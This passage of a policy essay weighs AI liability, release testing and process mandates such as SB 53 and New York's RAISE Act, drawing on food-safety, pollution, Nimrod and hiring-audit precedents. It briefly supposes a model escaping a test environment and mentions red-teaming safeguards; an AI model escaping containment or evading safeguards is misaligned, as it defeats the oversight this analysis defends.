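Supporters of liability have several answers to the problem of the company that can't pay, including a legal requirement that developers insure themselves against $100 billion of harm. A fair premium would fall by $100 million if the developer took the precaution in the example, so spending $50 million on it would save the developer money. The developer would then have the same incentive to take the precaution as a company that could pay for all the harm itself.

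But an insurer would have to price a disaster that has never happened and hold enough money to pay for it. Kierans and colleagues explain that in the American nuclear industry, for example, federal law caps liability for an accident at the most insurance available to the industry, so compensation could fall short of the damage from a severe accident. An insurer also needs to know whether a developer's precautions work. Without a good test, it might ask developers to fill in a checklist, and they would be doing paperwork for a private company instead of a regulator.

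Courts could also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' losses and can make up for the chance that a company escapes liability. If victims win only half the time, doubling the damages restores the right incentive, provided the company can pay. But a developer that has already lost its $10 billion has no reason to fear a bill for another $100 billion. The California Legislature allowed punitive damages in SB 1047 and let courts pursue affiliated companies if a developer had arranged its corporate structure to avoid liability. That would stop a rich parent company from using a poor subsidiary to avoid paying, but it wouldn't help if the whole group couldn't pay.

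Punitive damages might work better after a smaller accident. Suppose a model causes $50 million of damage in circumstances that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion. A court could add $100 million for the disaster the developer risked, and the developer could afford to pay. But the court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that never happened. This approach also works only if smaller accidents come before the catastrophe. One critic of Anthropic's letter worried that AI might advance so quickly that the first serious accident would already be too large for any developer to pay for.

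The state could go further and fine a developer for a near miss, such as a model that escapes from a test environment and is caught before it does damage. SB 1047's fines for an "imminent risk or threat to public safety" could have covered some of these cases. Such fines would give companies a reason to hide near misses, which officials often depend on them to report. The state would also have to judge how dangerous a harmless event had been. If it could do that reliably, it would have much of what it needs to test models before release, when there is still time to prevent harm.

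### What a release test needs

A release test needs a measure that tracks the real danger and a threshold for how much danger is too much. A test of hacking ability might measure whether a model can break into a copy of a hospital's computer network without human help. This would overstate the danger if defenders at real hospitals would notice the attack, and understate it if the testers didn't try hard enough to bring out what the model could do.

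Even with a perfect measure, the state would have to set a threshold for blocking a release. It might block a model that breaks into a computer system once in a hundred attempts, or only one that succeeds half the time. It would also have to decide whether to count the developer's safeguards, which may stop most users but not a determined criminal. Both decisions depend on how much risk the public should accept, which more testing can't settle.

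In July 2024, Anthropic asked the legislature to expect less precision and reproducibility in test procedures. It thought the field was far from ready, safety plans were still "wet clay", and early rules might lock the industry into poor practices. One reader replied that a company that couldn't write down its procedure precisely probably couldn't carry it out reliably. Writing a procedure down also lets other people find mistakes in it.

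Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose release Anthropic limited in April 2026, as proof that the danger from cyberattacks is real. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, now have practice testing models before release because Anthropic already submits its models to them. Biological risk is harder to assess, as Anthropic found when a large trial did not settle how much its model increased the risk.

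There are still too few qualified testers, and Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 framework that a mature system of independent evaluation doesn't yet exist. The framework would require developers to test their own models and, within six months of the law's passage, to regularly engage at least one qualified outside evaluator. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same problem in OpenAI's June blueprint, which left policymakers to create much of the system, including the thresholds and the institutions that apply them. The evaluator in OpenAI's blueprint also couldn't block a release, so although both companies support outside tests, they don't support the same rule.

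The threshold has changed even less. Under one option in Anthropic's framework, an agency could act if an assessment found that a model posed "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite its safeguards. This standard is hardly more exact than the "unreasonable risk" in SB 1047, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop the model. The improvement is that an independent evaluator would publish its own view of the risk instead of leaving the judgment to the developer.

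The government has begun to intervene in these decisions without waiting for an agreed measure. In June 2026, before Congress had settled on a test or threshold, federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*.

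## Do process mandates change what firms do?

Industry opponents and safety advocates agree that a firm can satisfy a process mandate without changing what it does. Researchers have studied whether firms usually do this for much longer in slaughterhouses and chemical plants than in AI companies. Modest improvements have often followed rules that require firms to plan, though it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the rules caused. Some firms have written nearly worthless plans.

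### Rules that make firms plan

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work they target. A government can tell a factory which equipment to use or limit what comes out of the chimney. Under management-based regulation, it requires the factory to study its own risks and write a plan for reducing them, and often to carry out the plan. Most of SB 53 is management-based regulation.

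The best type of rule depends on what the government can easily find out. If officials can measure the harm, they can limit it and let firms work out how to comply. If firms are much alike and their technology is stable, officials can prescribe a method that works. A planning rule makes most sense when neither is true. Frontier AI seems to fit, since there is no agreed measure of a model's safety and developers keep changing their methods. But as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge, the conditions that make it hard to set a standard can also make it hard for an official to recognize a good plan.

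American meat, poultry and fish processors must keep records similar to the restaurant's temperature log. Since the late 1990s, they have had to follow a system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, or HACCP. A plant lists what could contaminate its food at each stage and identifies the steps where it can control the danger, such as cooking or chilling. It sets a limit for each of those steps, monitors it, records the results and plans what to do if something goes wrong. Inspectors had previously relied on the look and smell of carcasses, which don't reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests can detect bacteria, but the results sometimes arrive after the meat has left for the shops.

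Three years after the rule reached fish processors, most still had plans that violated it. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration came once a year and usually examined one product line. About half the time that line wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in meat and poultry plants all the time, but when it reviewed 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44, including 42 that hadn't finished analyzing their hazards. The resident inspectors could check whether a plant followed its plan but couldn't judge whether the plan was any good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices said they might need five more years to review every plan.

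Results improved anyway, in food and in two other industries with planning rules, although each improvement has another possible explanation.

| Planning rule | What happened | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| HACCP in meat and poultry | *Salmonella* became 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the product | The department also set limits on *Salmonella* and tested for it |
| Federal rules on chemical accidents | Damage claims in the industry fell 40 percent from 1987 to 1997 | The first of the rules dates from 1992, halfway through the period |
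| Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals | Use fell 41 percent and emissions fell 87 percent in the 1990s | Many nearby states without such a law also beat the national average on emissions |

Coglianese and Lazer note that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. The *Salmonella* result is especially hard to interpret because it followed a planning rule combined with a substantive standard. Still, results can improve even when compliance is poor, because a plant with an incomplete hazard analysis may have considered more hazards than it did when no analysis was required.

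### What happened to toxic releases

Lori Bennear, an economist at Duke University, had a better comparison. In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws like the one in Massachusetts. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) covered just over 31,000 manufacturing plants across the country and compared changes at plants in those states with changes at plants elsewhere. A recession or a new federal rule that reduced pollution everywhere would have affected both groups.

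Plants under the planning laws cut their toxic releases more than other plants did and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for example by using less of a chemical. Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that Bennear, in an earlier presentation of the research, put the extra reduction at nearly 60,000 pounds compared with similar plants. The effect seems to have been temporary, lasting about six years after a state adopted its law, according to later accounts of the study.

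The main weakness is that the plants reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be a change in reporting. The 14 states also chose to adopt these laws, and they may have been putting pressure on polluters in other ways too.

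Despite those doubts, the result counts against the view that planning rules never change anything, especially because the Massachusetts law was weak. It required a factory to write a plan, have a state-authorized planner certify it and send a report to the state. It didn't require the factory to follow the plan, and it kept the plan from the public. SB 53 is stricter on both points.

Requiring a factory to write a plan can be useful even if the factory is free to ignore it, because somebody has to look for improvements. A manager may suspect that a cheaper and less toxic solvent exists, but the likely saving may not justify a month of an engineer's time. If the law requires the search and the engineer finds the solvent, the manager has good reason to buy it. Coglianese and Nash give this as a reason planning rules sometimes work. It would also explain why the effect might fade, since a factory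 eventually runs out of changes that pay for themselves.

If AI companies respond in the same way, having to write a safety framework might lead a developer to discover that nobody is monitoring one of its internal systems, a problem it could fix cheaply. The requirement would be much less likely to make the developer give up a profitable model.

Related programs have had mixed results. One survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities included some that had adopted environmental management systems because their customers demanded it. Managers at these facilities reported better energy use and recycling and fewer spills than managers at facilities without such systems, but no significant difference on other measures. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal program that began in 1998. They had made large reductions in pollution since 1992, but many of these came before the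 program began. Bennear and Coglianese, in *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, later described the gains from flexible rules as "marginal and at times only potential".

Compliance may also take little time. A participant at the conference that Coglianese and Nash summarize guessed that paperwork for one of the chemical-accident rules took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year, or about seven hours for each of the more than 15,000 facilities covered. A small benefit can justify a rule that takes so little time, though a frontier developer's duties probably take far longer.

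### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate the wider causes, and he published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009. He concluded that escaped fuel had probably touched a very hot air duct close to one of the fuel tanks. Engineers had created the danger over several decades, first by installing the ducts and later by adding equipment for in-flight refueling.

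The Nimrod had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew it up in the years before the accident for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. Anyone who studied how the fuel system and the hot ducts fitted together had a good chance of spotting the danger, and Haddon-Cave thought a careful safety case would have revealed it.

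BAE handed over its work on the Nimrod safety case with about 40 percent of the hazards still "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the job was finished. QinetiQ supported the result without reading BAE's reports, and the ministry's team didn't check it properly either. Haddon-Cave traces much of this to a belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which led people to treat the safety case as a document to fill in.

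The Nimrod is a warning for safety advocates in particular, although a single case, studied because it ended in disaster, can't show how often safety cases fail. A safety case asks for more than SB 53 does, because its writers have to argue that the system is safe instead of describing how they manage risk. The Nimrod's safety case also had an outside reviewer. Neither the requirement to argue for safety nor the reviewer helped, because nobody involved seriously considered that the aircraft might be dangerous. An AI company whose last five models caused no catastrophe could easily assume that the sixth is safe too.

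Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have the people responsible for the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would start by looking for danger.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has a process mandate for a different kind of AI. Under Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The auditor calculates how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the software. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if its software's ratios are very low, although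 it might face a lawsuit under ordinary discrimination law.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports, fewer than one for every 20 employers, and 13 notices to applicants.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such software. Others may use it in ways the law doesn't cover, because the law applies only when software replaces human judgment or substantially assists it. An employer whose recruiters read every application can decide that the software's score is just one consideration and that no audit is needed. Outsiders can't tell whether that is true. Wright and colleagues call this situation, in which a missing report could mean that an employer is obeying the law, ignoring it or exempt from it, "null compliance".

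The 18 reports are also hard to interpret. Nearly all the audits showed impact ratios above 0.8, a common threshold for flagging possible discrimination. The software may have been fair, but an employer that got a bad result could also have stopped using the software or decided that the law didn't apply, and the students would have found no audit. If some employers dropped biased software because of a bad result, the law worked, but a count of published audits would miss that benefit.

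The New York State Comptroller examined enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city agency in charge had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When the auditors tested the city's help line, operators sent most questions about hiring software to the wrong place. Few applicants would know to complain, because someone the software rejects may never learn that an employer used it.

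It is easier to tell whether SB 53 applies, because computing power and revenue are harder to dispute than whether software "substantially" assisted a recruiter. A company with $500 million in revenue also can't easily deny that it trains models.

### What people inside AI companies report

Researchers who study AI companies rarely measure harm and mostly ask employees what they do at work. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle concerns such as fairness, privacy and safety. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research.

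Researchers have found that companies have become more organized. In studies from before about 2022, developers tended to test for bias after a public embarrassment, or because one person on the team cared about it. Later studies describe specialized jobs and regular testing procedures. Some companies count good documentation toward an employee's performance targets.

Law seems to be part of the reason firms change what they do. In the early studies, privacy was the main concern developers mentioned, and they connected it with privacy laws in Europe and California. Employees who want more time or staff for this work often tell their managers that regulation is coming. Some companies have created policies and roles before any rule applied to them. A researcher who compares behavior just before and just after a law takes effect could therefore miss much of the law's effect.

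More than 120 of the 161 studies also report that companies give this work lower priority than building and releasing products. Studies of finance, health care and hiring, where privacy and discrimination laws already apply, found that companies often formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the training or support to do it. In one study, practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then chose some to justify the model. Edelman found similar behavior among employers, and Deng and colleagues warn that symbolic compliance may already be emerging in AI.

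The evidence has limits. About two-thirds of the studies relied on interviews, with an average of 27 people per study, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviewees may exaggerate how careful they are, or complain about a lack of resources as any department would. Most of the studies concern older systems that make predictions, such as who will repay a loan, so the findings may not apply to a lab racing to release a new model. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

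*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) looked much more closely at one small start-up that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. In November 2025, eight of its staff spent 90 minutes discussing 14 duties drawn from the EU AI Act. The strictest parts of the act didn't apply to the company's products, but its leaders wanted to prepare. The staff proposed a way to meet each duty and charted each proposal by its impact and the effort it would take.

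The developers rated duties highly if they thought users or developers would benefit. One was to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, which the product already did. Another was to keep automatic logs. The engineers wanted better logs anyway because customers often described errors incompletely, and one tool could satisfy the law and help them find bugs. The developers rated technical documentation and formal risk management as low impact and high effort. They thought these duties mainly served auditors, and they considered the documentation's benefit beyond compliance "negligible".

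The documents may still be useful despite that rating, since an inspector can need a record that teaches its writer nothing, such as a kitchen's log of fridge temperatures. But the rating does suggest that developers will put little care into a document for auditors unless an auditor reads it. The low score for risk management is more worrying, because risk management is the main subject of a frontier developer's safety framework. The staff felt they already dealt with risks informally as they tested and debugged their code. They may have been right, but trusting their experience misled the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case.

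Seven of the eight agreed that such duties compete with product improvements for time and resources. But some came away with a better opinion of the rules, and one said they no longer seemed so much like a "necessary evil". The study followed the company for only eight weeks, so it can't show whether those opinions lasted through the next deadline. One of the researchers was also the company's AI governance officer, so colleagues may have given polite answers.

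### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has applied for eleven months. The number of published frameworks is a poor measure of its effect, because the leading developers were already publishing them. Anthropic did add its Frontier Compliance Framework, but an outsider can't tell from the document whether anyone at the company now works differently.

Bennear could compare plants in 14 states with plants everywhere else. Researchers can't make that kind of comparison for SB 53, because it reached the large American developers all at once, and most of them also face the EU's rules. A before-and-after comparison could be badly misleading. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, for example, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, but its explanation had nothing to do with California. Researchers may have a better opportunity when a growing company passes $500 million in revenue and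 has to write its first full framework, because they could then see what the company changed.

An early dispute shows how hard it can be to tell whether a developer has followed its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards in case the model acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it had judged that this one couldn't. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

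The accusation doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. But without SB 53, the dispute would have been over a voluntary promise rather than a possible legal violation, and the legal stakes give outsiders a reason to read these documents closely. Still, OpenAI's defense depended on an unclear sentence it had written and its own judgment about the model, and only the attorney general could take the dispute to court.

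More information should arrive in 2027, when the state's first anonymized incident reports are due and the attorney general must start reporting on whistleblower disclosures. The number of incidents will be hard to interpret. A very low number could mean that models are safe, that the law's definition of an incident leaves out most of what goes wrong, or that companies aren't reporting. A rise the following year could mean more incidents or more honest reporting. The public still won't see the companies' confidential summaries of risk from internal use of their models.

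### When planning rules have worked

Regulators need people who can tell a good plan from a bad one. The Department of Agriculture had plenty of staff in its plants but too few who understood microbes. Canada, by contrast, required fish processors to get their plans approved before using them. Coglianese and Lazer think early review is most useful when the criteria for a good plan are unclear and firms are tempted to treat planning as a formality. Both seem true of frontier AI. The big drawback of early review is the cost of reading thousands of plans. California has only a few large frontier developers, so it could afford to have experts read every framework, if it could hire them.

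It also helps to test whether the plan works in practice. A meat plant with excellent records and a high rate of *Salmonella* has a bad plan, and the department's tests could reveal it. For AI, an outside team could try to get past the safeguards that a developer claims stop people from getting help with a weapon. The team would only need to find out whether that one claim in the framework is true, not whether the model is safe in general.

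Enforcement seems to matter even when a program looks cooperative. In the 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency set a public goal of cleaning up the Charles River in Boston, and the water improved greatly. Coglianese and Nash report that researchers who studied the project gave much of the credit to the inspections and legal actions that came with the goal. They add that some companies known for environmental leadership began to take the environment seriously only after regulators pursued them.

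The people who write the plan also have to want to find problems. One environmental consultant at the conference said that companies get better results from a management system when they adopt it to run themselves well than when they adopt it under pressure. A study of pulp and paper mills likewise found that the mills with the most committed managers polluted less. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections fits this pattern, since its writers cared about the weaknesses they were looking for. Because a law can't require people to care, a planning rule may have the least effect on the companies that most worry legislators.

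Finally, planning works best when the improvements it uncovers are cheap. Many conference participants thought that the largest environmental gains depend on big investments or a different business strategy, and they doubted that a planning rule could bring those about by itself. They suggested that the government would have to require particular technology or set a strict limit on pollution. A frontier developer can keep better logs cheaply, but delaying a model that would earn a billion dollars is expensive, and nothing in the record of planning rules suggests that a company will do that because it had to write a plan.

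## Has the shared criticism helped deregulation?

Safety advocates who call a law empty, hoping to get a stronger one, may inadvertently help people who want no law. This concern involves three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

1. Opponents of a rule cite safety advocates' criticisms of it.
2. Officials who weaken or block the rule give the box-ticking critique as a reason.
3. The result would have been different if safety advocates hadn't made the criticism.

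One claim can be true without the others. A trade group might quote an advocate in a letter that changes no votes. A governor might call a bill paperwork because a lobbyist did, without hearing from safety advocates. The third claim could be true even if the first two are false. If an advocacy group decides a weak bill isn't worth defending, legislators hear mostly from the bill's opponents, and there is no record of the calls the group didn't make.

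Deregulation means repealing, delaying or narrowing an existing rule. Vetoing a bill isn't deregulation, because the law stays as it was. When legislators weaken a bill and then pass it, companies end up with more duties than before, though fewer than the sponsor wanted.

### How an argument for more becomes an argument for less

The economist Albert Hirschman's lecture *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* looked at the reactions to successive advances in citizenship, beginning with equality before the law. Hirschman kept finding the same few objections to reform, which he named in a 1991 book. *Reactionary rhetoric*, on the blog Memex, reproduces his definitions. The perversity thesis holds that a reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The futility thesis holds that it will fail to "make a dent". The jeopardy thesis holds that it would do too much harm by endangering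 something people already have.

Most box-ticking complaints fit this scheme. Calling a duty empty is a futility argument. Critics who say that a rule diverts effort or gives false assurance are making perversity arguments, since they claim it could leave people less safe. The complaint about waste fits less well, but it becomes a jeopardy argument when a critic says that the waste will hurt innovation.

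The futility argument is the easiest of these to borrow because people can agree that a rule is useless whether they want it repealed or strengthened. It is also more convincing from a safety advocate, who seems to be speaking against their own interest, than from a company, which has an obvious motive to call a rule useless. A lobbyist could quote the advocate's criticism and leave out the request for a stronger rule.

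In *The rhetoric of reaction redux*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) notes that both left and right use these arguments. One of his examples from Hirschman is the claim that the welfare state mainly benefits the administrators and social workers who run it and leaves the basic structure of society unchanged. A critic of SB 53 could similarly say that the law mainly benefits compliance lawyers.

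An argument can fit one of Hirschman's three theses and still be right. Sunstein says that evidence sometimes supports the theses, though people often assert them without any. A hostile review of Hirschman's book in the Mises Review, a libertarian publication, fairly objects that almost anyone who accepts a proposal's aims but opposes the proposal has to argue in one of these ways. The Nimrod's safety case, for example, was close to futile, and it would have been useful for someone to say so before the aircraft caught fire. Hirschman's scheme helps explain how a criticism could pass from one side to the other, but it doesn't establish whether the criticism is correct.

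The legal scholar Elettra Bietti describes a broader danger in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020). When technology companies set up ethics boards and published principles, critics accused them of "ethics washing", or using the appearance of ethics to cover for what they did. Bietti argues that this accusation led people to trivialize ethics itself, treating it as nothing more than the boards and the publicity and losing sight of it as a way to examine what companies and governments should do.

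Something similar could happen with AI safety. A legislator who has often heard that safety frameworks are for show might decide that all risk assessment is for show, including the release tests that advocates want. The criticism would then hurt the stronger rule along with the weaker one. But Bietti only argues that this happens and doesn't measure how often. She also says that companies had already used the word "ethics" to support deregulation and self-regulation, so hollow promises can do this kind of damage even if nobody criticizes them, and an advocate who kept quiet about a hollow safety framework would also be taking a risk.

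Companies have borrowed a different argument from safety research. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) study how technologies meant to protect people can also help companies resist oversight. Some help a company avoid existing laws. For example, a messaging service that encrypts its users' messages can't hand them over to an investigator. Others help a company influence future laws, and Yew and Judge put safety evaluations in this group.

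They describe a circular argument. Companies say their tests are rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, but that the science of testing is too young for binding rules. The companies therefore say the government should help develop the science, and the resulting research makes the voluntary promises look more rigorous. Examples include a 2023 submission in which OpenAI called the science of risk evaluation "nascent", and Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, which made the same point against legislating too early.

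This shows that companies have used the safety field's honesty about its tests as an argument against binding rules. It is weaker evidence for the worry about box-ticking, because the companies were describing the weakness of tests, which is a reason to doubt a substantive standard, and were speaking for themselves instead of quoting an independent critic. Yew and Judge analyze what companies say. They don't try to show that it changed a vote or claim that the technologies fail to protect people. The companies' argument may be true even though it is convenient for them, as Anthropic's inconclusive trial on biological weapons suggests.

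### Four attempts to stop, weaken or delay AI rules

Four recent episodes offer a chance to test the three claims. They ended in different ways, and only two of them count as deregulation.

| Episode | What happened | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | The governor vetoed it, and the state passed the narrower SB 53 a year later | Non-enactment, then a new law |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025–26 | The governor signed it on condition that legislators rewrite it | Narrowing and delay, with some new duties |
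| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | The Senate removed it from a budget bill | Deregulation that Congress didn't enact |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI, 2026 | The EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI | Delay and some narrowing, with some new duties |

None of these was a plain repeal, since New York replaced the article that it repealed.

### Newsom's veto and the bill that followed

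In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom wrote that the bill "could give the public a false sense of security". This sounds like the box-ticking critique, since false assurance is one of the four complaints that critics make about paperwork.

Newsom instead objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous, and that the public would wrongly think the state had the problem under control. This could happen even if the rules for large models were excellent. The obvious remedy is to cover smaller models too, which means more regulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also linked the phrase to the bill's focus on large models.

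The rest of Newsom's message is hard to reconcile with the view that safety procedures are empty. He called the bill's standards "stringent" and objected that they would apply even to basic uses of a large model. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. In Hirschman's terms, he made a perversity argument about false security and a jeopardy argument about innovation, but he didn't say the bill would change nothing. He also didn't quote any safety advocates.

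The governor did ask for rules based on "empirical evidence and science" and pointed to unfinished federal work on testing. This resembles the argument from immature science that Yew and Judge describe. Safety researchers may have made that argument more respectable, but he would have known without them that AI was new.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not be his real ones. Transformer wrote that he gave in to industry pressure, despite a campaign for the bill that included Nobel laureates and Hollywood actors. Early in his veto message, Newsom mentioned that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. If pressure from those companies led to the veto, safety advocates' complaints about paperwork had little to do with it, especially since many advocates were campaigning for the bill.

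Supporters can accidentally strengthen a futility argument, though. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz answered the governor's description of the bill by saying that it mostly required a company to have a policy, disclose it and follow it. That is a good reply to someone who calls a bill crushing, but it sounds like agreement to someone who calls it empty. Any defense against one of these accusations can be quoted in support of the other.

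Safety-minded criticism affected SB 1047 most clearly before the veto, when legislators narrowed the bill to meet many of Anthropic's objections. But Anthropic had mainly objected to early enforcement, not to paperwork.

Legislators also deleted a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 shortly before the final vote. The audits would have started in 2030 and checked whether developers kept their promises. At about the time of the deletion, opponents were complaining privately to Senator Wiener's office about needless paperwork. SB 53 never included SB 1047's liability for catastrophes, and Transformer notes that the expert group Newsom appointed hardly discussed liability.

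The removal of the audit is the best candidate for a case in which the box-ticking critique changed a bill, since an audit costs money and produces documents. But the only evidence is the timing, and the complaint came from industry. Legislators also kept the frameworks, model reports and incident reports. If the complaint about paperwork had persuaded them, the audit was an odd thing to remove, because it would have shown whether the other documents were true.

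Some well-known opponents of SB 1047 later praised SB 53, including Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz; Dean Ball, a former White House adviser; and Ben Brooks, a Harvard researcher (Tran 2025, *Governing Frontier AI*). Perault and Ramaswamy, on behalf of Casado's firm, had complained about costly administrative processes, yet SB 53 consists almost entirely of such processes. People at the same firm can disagree, but this suggests that some opponents minded paperwork much less than liability and limits on releasing models. Tran reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and the Chamber of Progress still lobbied against SB 53, partly because they thought it would duplicate other reporting.

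### What New York took out and what it added

Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators promise to amend it, as New York governors often do. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed in June 2025, required large developers to put "appropriate safeguards" in place and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Hochul first offered to replace the text with California's, almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

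Legislators recovered some of their losses, winning a short deadline for incident reports, a new oversight office, and small changes in wording. In its plan, a developer must explain in detail how it will "handle" a risk, whereas Hochul's draft required it to explain only how it would "approach" one. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out the final terms.

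| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Final law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned |
| Maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 |
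| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a disaster | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Public report with each new model | None | Required |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | None | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule |
| Statement of who owns the company | None | At least every two years |
| Regulator's power to consider more reporting duties | None | Yes |

New York removed the release ban from the RAISE Act, cut the fines, delayed the start date and added paperwork. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the loss of the release ban perhaps the most significant change. The state gave up the part of the bill that safety advocates consider substantive and kept or expanded the part that both sides call box-ticking. This suggests that the box-ticking critique did not drive the negotiations, since it should have led to less paperwork.

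Hochul's explanation comes closer to the critique than Newsom's did. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote her objection that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This sounds like an industry complaint about burden combined with an advocate's complaint about vagueness. But her remedy, having developers publish frameworks with "standardized criteria", was a more detailed process mandate. She seems to have thought that companies couldn't tell what the bill required. That is a reasonable worry about a ban on "unreasonable" risk, but it is very different from the box-ticking criticism that companies could comply without changing anything.

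Industry pressure better explains the result. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported that AI companies and startups had asked for a law more like SB 53, and Hochul proposed one. Andrews' *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* also attributes the changes to technology industry pressure, which the sponsors resisted. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the sponsors, told City & State that technology and venture capital firms had been "trying to literally write their own AI safety laws for us". He had an interest in presenting the compromise as a victory over powerful opponents, but his account agrees with the others.

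Companies also had a sensible reason to want the two states' laws to match, since a developer can then use nearly the same documents in both. Federal pressure may also have made a familiar text more attractive. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order that President Trump signed on December 11, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE. It told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that got in the way of a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order didn't stop the law, and Berman and Oberfield regard Hochul's signature as an act of defiance.

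Several accounts overstate what the final negotiations removed. Cooley writes that they cut an annual outside audit and a section protecting whistleblowers, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights also says New York passed an audit requirement and then dropped it. The text that passed in June 2025 contains neither provision. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the audits were in the bill as introduced and that legislators removed the whistleblower section in an earlier amendment. New York did weaken the bill by dropping these provisions, but it did so before the governor became involved.

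Praise for SB 53 may have hurt RAISE more than criticism of SB 53 did. Assemblyman Bores, the other sponsor, said that some in industry had treated California's law as a "ceiling on AI safety". Once a respectable weaker law existed, a governor could adopt its text and still claim to lead the country. Dickens endorsed SB 53 because no stronger bill was competing with it, but that was true only in California. New York's legislature had already passed a stronger bill, and SB 53 became the replacement. An advocate who called SB 53 inadequate in the autumn of 2025 was making a case for RAISE as it stood.

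### The moratorium that the Senate removed

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The House passed it as part of President Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz championed a version that put states' grants for internet access at risk. Early on July 1, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill, as Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported.

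Supporters of the proposed ban on state AI regulation argued that state laws would do too much. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports their argument that differing state rules would make it harder for American firms to compete with China. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulations. These arguments work only if the laws have some effect on companies. Apart from avoiding the cost of paperwork, someone who believed the laws were empty would have less reason to ask Congress to override them.

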